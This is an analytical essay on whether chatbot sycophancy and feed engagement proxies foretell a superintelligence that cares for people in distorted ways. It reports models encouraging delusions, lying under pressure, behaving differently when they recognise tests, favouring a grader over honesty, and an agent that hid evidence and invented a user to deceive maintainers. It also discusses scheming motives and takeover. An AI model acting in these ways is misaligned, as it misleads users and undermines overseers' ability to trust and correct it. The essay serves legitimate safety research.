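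Repairs can also reduce users' approval. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. Developers who respond to every complaint could end up alternating between the two.

Anthropic's published tests of its 2026 models show a similar trade-off. The company reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that replies with an overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone became slightly more common. A test that counted only agreement would miss this change in tone and would give an excellent score to a model that contradicted everyone.

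Results on user well-being, which cover subjects such as suicide and eating disorders, show no steady improvement. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were similar to earlier models overall but handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse. Anthropic says it largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions the models receive on its website. That fix is quick, but it may not protect people who use the models through another company's app.

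Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released that September, describes mixed results on safety and well-being. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to lie. This is relevant to flattery because a small lie to please someone usually looks harmless.

Developers' scores may also overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use, because newer models often recognise a test. In a November post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of test conversations, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating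 how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction, though Anthropic had found only modest effects for Sonnet 5.

### Writing care into a constitution

Lowering a model's sycophancy score removes a fault but doesn't specify what treating people well would involve. Anthropic tried to specify this in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training, which explains how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because Claude adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. It also wants Claude to avoid being paternalistic or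 preachy.

This is close to the opposite of training on hearts, at least in intention. It is less clear whether the words change behaviour. Anthropic says it aimed the later training of Fable 5.1 at the values in the constitution, and Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better and flattered less than Sonnet 4.6. But successive models differ in many other ways. A convincing test would be to train two copies of a model on constitutions that differ only in the passages about users' interests, and compare how they advise people.

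There is some evidence that written principles can affect sycophancy, but it is discouraging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading instructions for values such as empathy produced slightly more sycophancy than the opposite instructions did. Even when the principles describe care, a grader still has to decide which replies count as caring, and it can be wrong in the same way as a rater with a thumbs-up button.

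### Should developers optimize well-being directly?

Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in version of their assistants that they train and test for long-term well-being. The proposal is meant for conversations about relationships, habits and difficult decisions, and would leave coding and summarizing unchanged. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them as a coach would. When the assistant disagreed, it would give reasons, and the user could overrule it.

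The main example is a woman who keeps asking whether a man is romantically interested in her. Each time, the assistant tells her that he is probably just busy. No single answer is terrible, and she may like all of them, but over several weeks the answers delay an honest look at the situation. Ratings of individual replies can't capture this delay.

Anderson and colleagues describe several training signals that might repair the proxy. The method needing the fewest resources would score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A method needing more would train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The one needing the most would follow people over time and favour the kinds of conversation that led to less regret or greater clarity.

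All of these are still proxies. An assistant trained to minimize regret a month later might discourage people from trying difficult things, such as starting a business, because few people would regret not trying. One trained to raise life satisfaction might persuade people to expect less. In the Claude study, people who had adopted a false belief still rated those conversations well, so a survey might record a delusion as an improvement.

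The better argument for the proposal is that it could improve on current practice. Anderson and colleagues point out that developers already optimize approval and engagement, which affect people's lives whether or not anyone measures the effect. A rough measure of regret could catch harms that a thumbs-up can't. They also propose using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training later only if the surveys prove valid. Developers would be wise to keep at least some of the surveys out of training permanently, because a developer that trains on every measure it trusts has no independent way to check the result.

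The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Anderson and colleagues rely on consent, but they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. An opt-in mode is easier to defend than an assistant that decides for everyone what a good life involves. But if people use it as rarely as they use the controls on their feeds, it will help few of them, and someone who enjoys an assistant's flattery has little reason to turn the mode on. Making it the default would reach those people, but it would also impose on them a view of their own good that they never chose.

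### How did anyone notice?

The speed of a repair depends first on somebody seeing the problem.

| Problem | How it came to light | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users and staff read its replies | Two days after full release |
| Worse handling of self-harm by Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic ran its standard tests | Reported with the models' release |
| More late-night use after sleep reminders | Researchers compared randomly assigned groups | Measurable within a week, published four years later |
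| No well-being gain from Facebook's new ranking | Facebook surveyed users with and without it | Six months |
| Lower activity after Facebook removed quality ratings | Facebook kept a separate group of users | Between one month and two years |

Developers fixed problems fastest when the fault was visible in a single reply that anyone could read and post online, as with GPT-4o. They were slower when no individual user could have reported the effect. For example, a person who stays up late doesn't know how long she would have stayed up without the reminder. Measuring that requires a comparison group, and the company decides whether to keep one and whether to publish the result. Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's experiments comes from leaks.

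Stray and colleagues add that designers mostly fix the problems they can see, which tend to be those that affect people like themselves. Defining a problem, collecting labelled examples and training a model to detect it can then take months or years. A user who is grateful for a false belief that an assistant encouraged won't complain, and each reply may look harmless on its own. To find out how many such users there are, a company would have to give a random group a more careful assistant for many months, then compare that group's beliefs and satisfaction with those of other users.

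## Do these cases tell us anything about a superintelligence that cares in the wrong way?

Developers have fixed some faulty proxies within days and left others in place for years, but they could have changed or switched off every one of these products. An argument from a flattering chatbot to a superintelligence that keeps people in a condition they would hate requires several more steps, some of which are easy to leave unstated.

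### The argument, premise by premise

A fairly complete version of the argument has seven premises:

1. Developers will train advanced AI on a proxy for human welfare, such as approval.
2. Optimizing the proxy hard enough leaves people worse off.
3. Developers won't replace the proxy before the AI becomes too powerful for them to correct.
4. Training on the proxy gives the AI an aim close to the proxy, which it also pursues outside training.
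5. The AI keeps this aim when it becomes a superintelligence, and can't achieve it without living people.
6. The most effective way to achieve the aim is to change people or their lives in ways they would reject.
7. Nobody can stop a superintelligence from doing this.

If all seven are true, a superintelligence will preserve people in a form they would reject.

| Premise | What today's cases contribute |
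| --- | --- |
| 1. Training on a proxy | Strong evidence about current products, though some developers also train on written principles |
| 2. Harm from optimizing it | Clear in simulations, mixed for real feeds and assistants |
| 3. No correction in time | Mixed, and only about systems that developers could switch off |
| 4. An aim close to the proxy | Very little |
| 5. An aim that lasts and requires people | None |
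| 6. Changing people | A little, from X's effect on political views and from simulated recommenders |
| 7. Nobody can stop it | None |

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Feeds provide no evidence about it, because engineers write a feed's scoring formula. An assistant might have acquired an aim during training, but we would expect flattery whether the system seeks approval, imitates agreeable writing, or follows an instruction to be agreeable.

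The fifth premise, that the AI aims at the approval of actual people, is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it. An AI that aimed only at thumbs-up clicks could produce the clicks itself or build simple machines to do so, and it would have no use for people.

The argument also depends on seven premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all seven are true would be only 21%. The 80% figure is illustrative, and the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. For example, an AI might acquire a warped fondness for people from human writing instead of from ratings.

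### Assistants that seem to know better

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same incidents to argue for a different prediction. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. In August 2025 they wrote an online supplement to the book, *AI-Induced Psychosis*, about people who developed delusions while talking to chatbots.

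They think it matters that assistants encourage delusions while seeming to know better, and that this continues even though developers are trying hard to stop it. They reject the simple inference that small harms today will become large harms later, because chatbots also do a lot of good, such as suggesting diagnoses that doctors had missed.

An assistant will readily agree that it shouldn't push anyone towards psychosis, and can explain how to avoid it. Yet when conversations have turned to grand discoveries and impossible technology, ChatGPT has told users that they are brilliant and encouraged them to go further. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a man called John, who agrees that flattering people on the edge of psychosis is dangerous but regularly tells such friends that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe. We wouldn't give John great power, even if he helped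 most people and some of his friends would have become ill anyway.

This comparison answers well the objection that many of these users were already vulnerable. It is a reason to distrust John, but we can't predict from it what he would do with power. He might surround himself with deluded admirers or lose interest in people altogether.

It is also unclear whether the assistant knows better during the conversation itself. One chatbot drew a man named Allan Brooks into a delusion, and he escaped partly by describing his ideas to a second chatbot, which quickly recognised them as baseless. *New York Times* journalists then found that the second chatbot could be led into the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a case of a model failing to act on what it knows. But a long conversation full of agreement may also change what a model treats as plausible. If so, its judgement has failed,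 and we needn't suppose that it has a strange drive. Researchers could test this by stopping a conversation halfway and asking the assistant whether the user seems deluded. If it answered yes and then kept encouraging the user, ignorance would be a poor explanation for its behaviour.

They also point out that the problem persisted for months after OpenAI began trying to fix it in April 2025. They cite conversations from July in which assistants still slipped into encouraging delusions, and complaints from 19 August that ChatGPT was still fawning, even after the release of GPT-5, which was sycophantic less often in OpenAI's own tests. They expect companies to suppress most of the visible behaviour eventually but doubt that this will fix the underlying cause, which they summarise as "you don't get what you train for". They see the cases as direct evidence of "weird, alien drives".

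Conversations in which a model encourages a user's belief in their own brilliance are disturbing, but the model's behaviour isn't obviously alien. Courtiers, fraudsters and cult recruiters have long flattered people with grand ideas about themselves, and models are trained on a great deal of writing about them. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that models learn much of their validating style by imitating examples. Models do seem unlike humans in how readily the same system gives sensible advice in one conversation and nonsense in the next, with no apparent gain from either.

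Yudkowsky and Soares also note that ChatGPT doesn't appear to have a strategy for getting as much deluded affirmation as it can, which counts against the fourth premise. When it gains influence over a hedge fund manager, for instance, it doesn't persuade him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. An AI that had adopted approval as a lasting aim might try something like that once it was capable enough.

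### Many ways of caring a little

If assistants acquire strange drives, some might still include a little concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this hope on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". A billionth of the universe's resources would be plenty for humanity, so even a very weak preference sounds reassuring.

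They doubt it would help, because the phrase can mean many things. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might keep people apart for their safety and give each of them a limited supply of wishes, and all but the most cautious would ruin their own minds or lives with them. It might satisfy people's spite as faithfully as their love, or hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. It might also let humanity develop but steer that development towards something the AI preferred.

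Several of these resemble the proxies companies already use. An AI that grants wishes optimizes stated preferences. One that satisfies every impulse, including the cruel ones, treats behaviour as proof of what people want, as an engagement-based feed does. An AI that steers human development deliberately does what recommenders in simulations do when they change users' tastes. So the list gives some idea of what distorted care might look like on a large scale.

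The AI's other preferences would also distort its concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to conservationists, who like nature but might remove its most agonizing parasites if they could. An AI that liked humans might want to change them too.

They actually expect that "reality never starts down this path to begin with". One reason they give is that engineers who could give an AI nearly every human value would almost surely have the skill to prevent it from acting before they had finished. Their example is a superintelligence that shares every human value except the desire for novelty, and so makes everyone repeat the same best day forever.

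This is a good argument against near misses that come from careful engineering. It is weaker if an AI can get close to human values without anyone having the skill to engineer them. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and they might absorb something like human concern from it while still lacking an essential part. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that humanlike values will arise naturally, citing the delusion cases as evidence. Their confidence that near misses are unlikely therefore depends partly on how alien those cases are.

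### What would tell the two futures apart?

The same transcripts are therefore evidence both for a superintelligence that keeps people alive but treats them badly and for one that kills them. To tell these two futures apart, we would need to know what the assistant's flattery depends on.

One useful experiment would be to change what earns approval, for example by letting an assistant learn that a particular user dislikes praise and is more grateful for criticism. If the assistant aims for something close to approval, it should stop flattering her. If it has a strange drive that merely happened to produce approval in training, it might continue its grandiose talk even when this annoys her or when no human is present. An assistant with no lasting aim would do whatever its instructions and the conversation so far suggested.

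Williams and colleagues' experiment already provides some evidence of this kind. The trained assistant encouraged the users who rewarded encouragement and behaved sensibly with the rest. Its behaviour followed the reward closely, which fits an approval-like aim better than a strange drive. But the models were small and were tested on situations similar to their training, and the two explanations differ most in unfamiliar situations.

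Another experiment would let a capable assistant choose between spending an hour helping a real person and spending a minute running a simulated user that gives the same high rating. If it reliably chose the real person, even when nobody seemed to be checking, this would support the premise that its aim requires living people. Choosing the simulated user would suggest that a more powerful version might dispense with people entirely. Williams and colleagues' experiment can't test this, because all of its users were simulated.

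Neither result would be conclusive. An AI that recognised the experiment might act as its developers hoped, and its aims might change as it became more capable. But each result would be more likely under one future than the other, unlike another transcript of a chatbot flattering someone.

### Would an AI care about what people actually want?

In 2023, Paul Christiano argued in the comments under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that Soares and Yudkowsky are too confident that an AI would have no concern for people. Christiano helped invent RLHF at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center. He objected to treating death as nearly certain, though he still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

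Christiano uses people's treatment of cows as an example. He thinks people care, at least slightly, about what actual cows want, try to understand it, and would avoid doing something the cows would find perverse if they understood what was being done. If people only liked the look of cows, they could replace them with "highly optimized cow-shaped objects". He estimates that humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to the preferences of weak creatures. An AI would need far less generosity than that to meet humanity's current energy needs, because a trillionth of the Sun's output is roughly twenty times the energy that humanity uses today.

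He concedes that humans are only one example of an intelligent species, but thinks one example is still evidence. No one designed humans to be kind to cows, whereas developers train AI on human writing and reward it for being kind to people. He finds it hard to see why this difference should make slight kindness millions of times less likely in AI than in humans.

Soares doubts that even humans have this kind of concern. He suspects that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. He also thinks it is easy to wreck people by fulfilling their preferences before they have the wisdom to choose well. Many teenagers, for example, would permanently commit to their philosophies if somebody gave them the power. He lists both revealed and stated preferences among the things an AI might serve by mistake.

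Christiano answers that ordinary kindness involves correcting mistakes. Most people try something else when the person they're helping strongly dislikes the help. A helper can notice that people don't want to die without having a perfect theory of human welfare.

This is probably the most important point in the exchange for distorted care, since an AI that listened to objections would struggle to keep people in a form they reject. Today's assistants do listen to objections, and even give in too easily. But consulting people protects them only if the AI doesn't influence their answers. In a study by Williams and colleagues, one assistant talked users out of making bookings, and those users rated the conversation well. A superintelligence that wanted people's consent could get it by persuading them, or by changing them until they no longer objected.

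Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects that an AI with some concern for humans would, after enough reflection, direct that concern towards a "superstimuli-human-ideal" instead of the people who exist. This is close to Christiano's example of cow-shaped objects, with humans in place of cows. An AI that learned from ratings what a satisfied person looks like might make beings that look more satisfied than any human could. Christiano replied that Habryka seemed to be claiming that humans would also abandon existing creatures after enough reflection, and Christiano doubts that they would.

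Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk and decision theory, accepted for the sake of argument that an AI might have a tiny preference for protecting weak creatures. He asked why it wouldn't also have other tiny human-like preferences, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies or exercising arbitrary power. He thought he might prefer, from a purely selfish point of view, that a misaligned AI kill everyone. He also worried that readers would take Christiano to mean that half of these futures are small utopias.

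Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what people want. But he thought training was much less likely than evolution to produce spite, because training doesn't reward it. Dai suggested that spite could come from training many AIs to compete, or from trying to teach an AI about justice.

Christiano seems to be right about spite in current assistants, since developers reward them for being agreeable. But Dai's broader point still stands. People care somewhat about animals, yet they spend far more on farming them than on protecting them, which shows how little a weak preference guarantees. If an AI's concern for people were one preference among many, its other preferences could determine most of what happened to people. Approval-trained assistants make it easy to imagine one such preference, a liking for people who are easily pleased.

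### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano has since become more alarmed about the near future. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series organised by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that the two men called RLHF a temporary fix. They said that training rewards AIs for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that AIs are learning to game the scoring.

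Christiano's main example, which doesn't involve flattery, comes from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent based on Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid the evidence and invented another user to persuade them that its request was reasonable.

This supports the worry that developers train on bad proxies and can't rely on people to catch the consequences. But it counts against the idea that such training produces distorted care. The agent treated people as an obstacle, and a superintelligence that cared about a score like this would have little reason to keep anyone alive once it controlled the score. Flattering users and deceiving a maintainer may come from the same kind of training, but they suggest quite different roles for people once an AI controls its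 score.

According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano told the audience that many people would probably die during or soon after an AI takeover, and that even if they didn't, the takeover would end human self-determination. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at about even if AI development continued as fast as possible. People might survive a takeover because an AI cared about them in a distorted way, or because killing them wasn't worth the trouble.

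Christiano also doubts that developers can keep repairing the proxy indefinitely. In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that better grading of AI behaviour will help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. This is an expert's judgement about the third premise, and it goes well beyond what the record of repairs to feeds and chatbots could show.

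### Are worried observers counting only the bad incidents?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accuses people who worry about AI of trying to "have the evidence both ways". His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist in 2023. He argues that they treated Sydney as evidence that AI is hard to align, but didn't treat the rarity of such incidents as evidence that alignment is easier. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, mainly a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

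He makes an exception for people who use incidents only to illustrate a view they hold for other reasons. That exception doesn't cover Yudkowsky and Soares, who call the delusion cases evidence. If months of failed repairs support their view, successful repairs should count against it, at least a little. They also predict that companies will mostly solve the problem eventually, which somewhat protects their view from that objection, but a view that allows for both failure and success can't gain much support from either.

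They do have a partial answer to Carlsmith. An assistant that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% good, because developers trained it to behave well in ordinary conversations. A system with strange drives and one with decent motives would both usually be polite, so more polite conversations do little to help us distinguish them, and a single bizarre one may help more.

This works for ordinary conversations but less well for unfamiliar ones. Carlsmith claims that models' good behaviour has also carried over fairly well to situations unlike those in training, which would be less likely if they had alien drives. He adds that misbehaving models have mostly pursued goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task. But he still finds some records of models' reasoning creepy, thinks their motives may well be strange, and agrees that if a superintelligence optimized hard enough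 for a long-term goal that isn't exactly right, the result could be an almost worthless world. He is more optimistic mainly because he thinks developers can build AI that safely follows instructions instead.

### How much should one incident change our minds?

Some invented numbers make this dispute easier to follow. Suppose we start with a 30% probability that current methods would lead to a superintelligence with distorted care. We then learn that a popular chatbot has encouraged people's delusions. We think such an incident had a 90% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The new probability is:

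(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

Next we learn that the developer has reduced the problem and that severe cases are a small share of conversations. Suppose this had a 50% chance if the hypothesis is true and an 80% chance if it is false:

(0.27 × 0.50) / (0.27 × 0.50 + 0.42 × 0.80) = 0.135 / 0.471 ≈ 29%

Someone who stopped after the first calculation would conclude that the evidence supports the hypothesis, but all of the evidence together slightly lowers its probability. This is Carlsmith's complaint, put in numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the repair was just as likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the probability should stay at 39%. The disagreement would then be about whether repairs are evidence at all.

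The 60% figure also combines two very different possibilities. The next table splits the 70% chance that the hypothesis is false between a future in which strange drives lead an AI to kill everyone and one in which things go well. The average likelihood across the two futures is still 60%.

| Future | Before the incident | Chance of such an incident | After the incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
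| Distorted care | 30% | 90% | 39% |
| Strange drives, and everyone dies | 30% | 90% | 39% |
| Things go well | 40% | 37.5% | 22% |

The incident is a reason to expect worse outcomes overall, but it doesn't change how likely distorted care is relative to extinction. So a person could reasonably become more worried about AI because of these cases without becoming more confident that the danger is distorted care.

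Repeating the first calculation for every news story would also be a mistake. If we treated ten stories as independent evidence of equal strength, the probability would rise from 30% to 96%. But if all ten users had talked to the same flattering model, the stories would share one cause. After the first few, another would be much less surprising, so it should change our minds much less.

Journalists also choose which stories to tell. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot. If it contributed to a delusion in 1 user in 10 million each year, there would be 50 cases. If it did so in 1 user in 100,000, there would be 5,000. Newspapers could fill a dozen long articles either way, so we couldn't tell from a dozen articles whether the chatbot was fairly safe or dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that different outlets mostly reported on different people, which shows that journalists weren't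 all repeating one story, but not how common such cases are.

Selection can hide bad cases too, since people who are happy with a false belief rarely complain. Striking stories may make sudden breakdowns look more common than they are, while quieter harm goes unnoticed. Counting the affected people in a random sample of users would give much better evidence than news stories.

### Motives or business incentives?

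Companies may have caused much of the harm by choosing what to reward and what to tell their assistants. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI's standing instructions to ChatGPT were to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and to "match the user's vibe". Three days later, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to be direct and avoid flattery, as *AI-Induced Psychosis* recounts. If ChatGPT praised an excitable user's grand theory during those days, it was partly following instructions.

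OpenAI also had reasons not to remove flattery completely. When it introduced GPT-5, it acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. In April, other goals had also influenced its decision to launch the update and its choice of which earlier version to restore. This makes it harder to accept Yudkowsky and Soares's description of developers who tried hard and failed. The problem may have lasted for months partly because fixing it competed with other goals.

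Incentives explain everyday flattery better than they explain the worst delusions. A company may profit from users who feel appreciated, but it gains little from one who stops taking his medication or believes he is a messiah, especially once newspapers report it. If OpenAI could have kept the pleasant flattery and removed the dangerous kind, it presumably would have quickly done so. So the cases show that developers lacked precise control over their assistants' behavior, though not that the assistants had motives of their own.

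If incentives explain these cases, the fourth premise is less plausible, because an assistant that flatters on instruction need not have acquired any aim. But the first and third premises are stronger, since the same companies are trying to build superintelligence under similar competitive pressure. A company that profits from approval will also train its systems harder to win it, and that training may eventually give a more capable system a real aim.

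Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by removing the incentive to flatter. A developer would instruct an assistant not to flatter, reward it consistently for candour, and accept any loss of users. If the flattery then disappeared, even in unfamiliar situations, business decisions would be enough to explain it. If it kept returning in new forms, the developer would have reason to suspect that training had produced something unintended.

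## Where does the comparison with superintelligence fail?

A superintelligence would differ from a feed or a chatbot in what it pursued, how much it understood, how much it could change and whether anyone could correct it. Some of these differences make today's products too alarming a guide to the future, and others make them too reassuring.

### What training rewards and what a system pursues

A company's engineers can read and change its feed's aim because it is written in a scoring formula. An assistant trained on approval has no such formula. Training made highly rated answers more likely, but a model can earn approval without having it as a goal, just as a waiter who earns good tips may care only about his acting career.

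*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever processes inside a model led to well-rewarded behaviour, and that it can't distinguish between processes that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose raters give higher scores to answers that open with praise. Training will strengthen the tendency to praise, whether it comes from a habit picked up from human writing, an attempt to please the rater or a long-term plan that requires good scores.

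The essay describes three families of motives that could all earn the maximum reward. Fitness-seekers, which include reward-seekers, pursue reward or something closely tied to it. Schemers have some other long-term goal and score well so that developers will deploy them. Kludges have a mix of narrower drives and habits that together score well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay by the same writer, describes these families as central but not exhaustive.

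Applied to an assistant trained on thumbs-up, the idea gives possibilities like these, all of which would look the same during training:

| What the assistant pursues | What it might do if nobody could stop it |
| --- | --- |
| The score itself | Take over the scoring |
| An unrelated long-term goal | Pursue that goal, with or without people |
| Nothing lasting, because it has only habits | Go on flattering, or behave unpredictably |
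| People being pleased with it | Arrange for people to be pleased all the time |

Only the last row resembles distorted care. It is hard to say which row is most likely, because the essay's considerations conflict. A general motive such as seeking reward also works in situations the model hasn't met, so varied training should favour it over a patchwork. But habits are faster than reasoning about rewards, and current models still stay fairly close to what they learned from human text. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the framework omits the important question of how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

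Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to measure part of this gap. They tested whether a model does what its developers want or what its grader, the automated process that scores its work, will reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

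| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern, because the leadership wanted the task finished whenever the grader wanted honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences tended to become more influential during training. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

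These versions of o3 were trained for capabilities and had no safety training, so they may not represent finished products. The results also may not apply to ordinary chat. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model could reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but follow rough rules for satisfying users in conversation. The essay on behavioral selection mentions a similar case at Anthropic, where a model was inclined to cheat for reward in coding but behaved well in chat.

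Today's flattery makes the risk of distorted care look better supported than it is, because it is poor evidence that a more powerful system would want anything from people. It doesn't make the other dangers smaller, since a pleasant assistant might be pursuing a goal that doesn't involve people. The aim that grew stronger in o3, for example, concerned a grader that was software.

### Errors that more knowledge would remove

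A recommender has no concept of welfare. A delighted viewer and one who can't stop watching can leave the same record of clicks. An assistant can explain the difference, and a superintelligence would understand it better than any psychologist. It wouldn't mistakenly refill the chips, as the party host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example does after seeing guests eat them.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes this reasoning further, arguing that a superintelligence that decided to keep humanity's future going would do so as well as possible with whatever resources it allotted. It would even know not to over-optimize or solve so many problems that people had no meaningful challenges left. The essay's concern is the size of the allotment, because people with few resources could never grow to match the AIs in charge. They would be comfortable and permanently powerless, which would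 be a serious loss, but not the kind of distorted care that engagement optimization and sycophancy produce.

This is a good argument about errors of ignorance. It works only if the AI has already decided to do what is good for people, though, and knowledge has a different effect on an AI with another aim:

| | Aims at her good | Aims at her approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understands her poorly | Makes honest mistakes and corrects them as it learns | Flatters her clumsily, so she may notice |
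| Understands her fully | Helps her | Flatters her so well that she never notices |

In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a pill that would make you want to murder people. You would refuse it, even though you know you would enjoy murder after taking it. Understanding the preferences you would then have gives you no reason to adopt them. Similarly, an AI that aimed at approval could understand exactly why people objected to its methods and still see no mistake to correct.

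There is still some reason to think knowledge could improve an AI's motives. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn what people mean by helpfulness and honesty before developers start rewarding those qualities, so training could attach motives to concepts the models already have. He acknowledges that a model can have a concept without caring about it.

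Yudkowsky and Soares accept a related possibility in principle. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI whose goal is to do what people mean, so its builders wouldn't have to list every human value. The builders would still have to give it the right idea of who counts as humanity and what those people are trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unrealistic for AIs that developers grow through training and don't understand in detail.

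Differences in knowledge make the comparison misleading in both directions. Feeds fail people partly because they lack information, so judging from them would overstate how often a superintelligence would hurt anyone by accident. But current systems also lack the information needed to exploit people thoroughly. Users caught GPT-4o's flattery within days because much of it was ridiculous, such as its praise for a soggy cereal café. A system that understood them better would have flattered them more plausibly.

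### A much larger set of options

A feed can only choose among posts that somebody has written. An assistant can write any sentence, but the user still has to read it and decide what to do. A superintelligence might be able to change where people live, whom they meet and how their brains work. In the next table, an imaginary system always tries to make a woman report being as satisfied as possible. Only its options change, and the scores are invented.

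| What the system can change | Its best option | Reported satisfaction (out of 100) | Her opinion if asked beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The order of posts | Put funny ones first | 62 | Fine |
| The words of a reply | Praise her plans | 70 | Pleasant, perhaps suspicious |
| Her job, home and friends | Surround her with people who always agree | 85 | Disturbing |
| Her brain | Make her unable to feel dissatisfied | 100 | Horrifying |

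Someone who had observed only the first two rows might reasonably conclude that the aim was a bit shallow but mostly harmless.

Writers on AI risk call the general version of this worry the fragility of value: if an AI's values are slightly wrong, optimizing for them hard enough creates a world with almost no value by human standards. In Carlsmith's summary of the usual argument, slightly wrong values mostly agree with the right ones over a limited range of options, but an AI that optimizes to an extreme searches a vastly larger range, where the agreement breaks down. The option that scores highest on the wrong values is then no better on average, by the right values, than one picked at random. Since nearly all random arrangements of matter contain nobody, the expected result is close to worthless.

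El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same pattern for heavy-tailed errors, where very strict selection did no better than chance. The argument is also a problem for predictions of distorted care because, taken at face value, it implies that an empty universe is much more likely than one full of badly treated people. An AI would treat people badly on a large scale only if its values were wrong in a rather specific way that kept people in its plans but distorted something else about them.

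Carlsmith hasn't seen anyone rigorously work out the argument that small differences in values become disastrous under extreme optimization. He notes that the argument would also apply to people, since two friends have slightly different values, as does one person at 20 compared with the same person at 60. If it holds, we should also fear what most people would do to the universe, judged by one another's standards. That fear may be justified, and AIs probably differ from us more than we differ from each other. Carlsmith also identifies exceptions, including values that mainly oppose suffering and values that give some weight to how things go by other people's standards.

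Yudkowsky relies on the argument less than he used to, because he expects current methods to give AI aims that are more than slightly wrong. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he describes an AI whose aims look roughly right in training, but says that "their max outside the training distribution is way different".

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, are less worried by flawed aims. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that sycophancy and the other misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite are human failings and so don't suggest alien minds. They add that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs of similar moral character. But we can live with flatterers partly because they can do little besides flatter. Ordinary vanity or resentment could be terrible in someone able to redesign everyone else's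 life, so it is little comfort that such a flaw is human. Today's cases therefore understate how much harm the same flaw could do in an AI with more options.

### When people can no longer say no

Users of current products can leave, rivals can offer them something better, and OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how much protection the first of these gives. In their example with v fixed at 3, the platform stops making its content more moreish at p = 0.8, because beyond that point people stay away. Suppose they couldn't. The same formulas then give:

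| Moreishness p | Average session (items) | User's welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 21 | −15 |
| 0.99 | 101 | −95 |

The platform's aim and the user's psychology are the same in every row.

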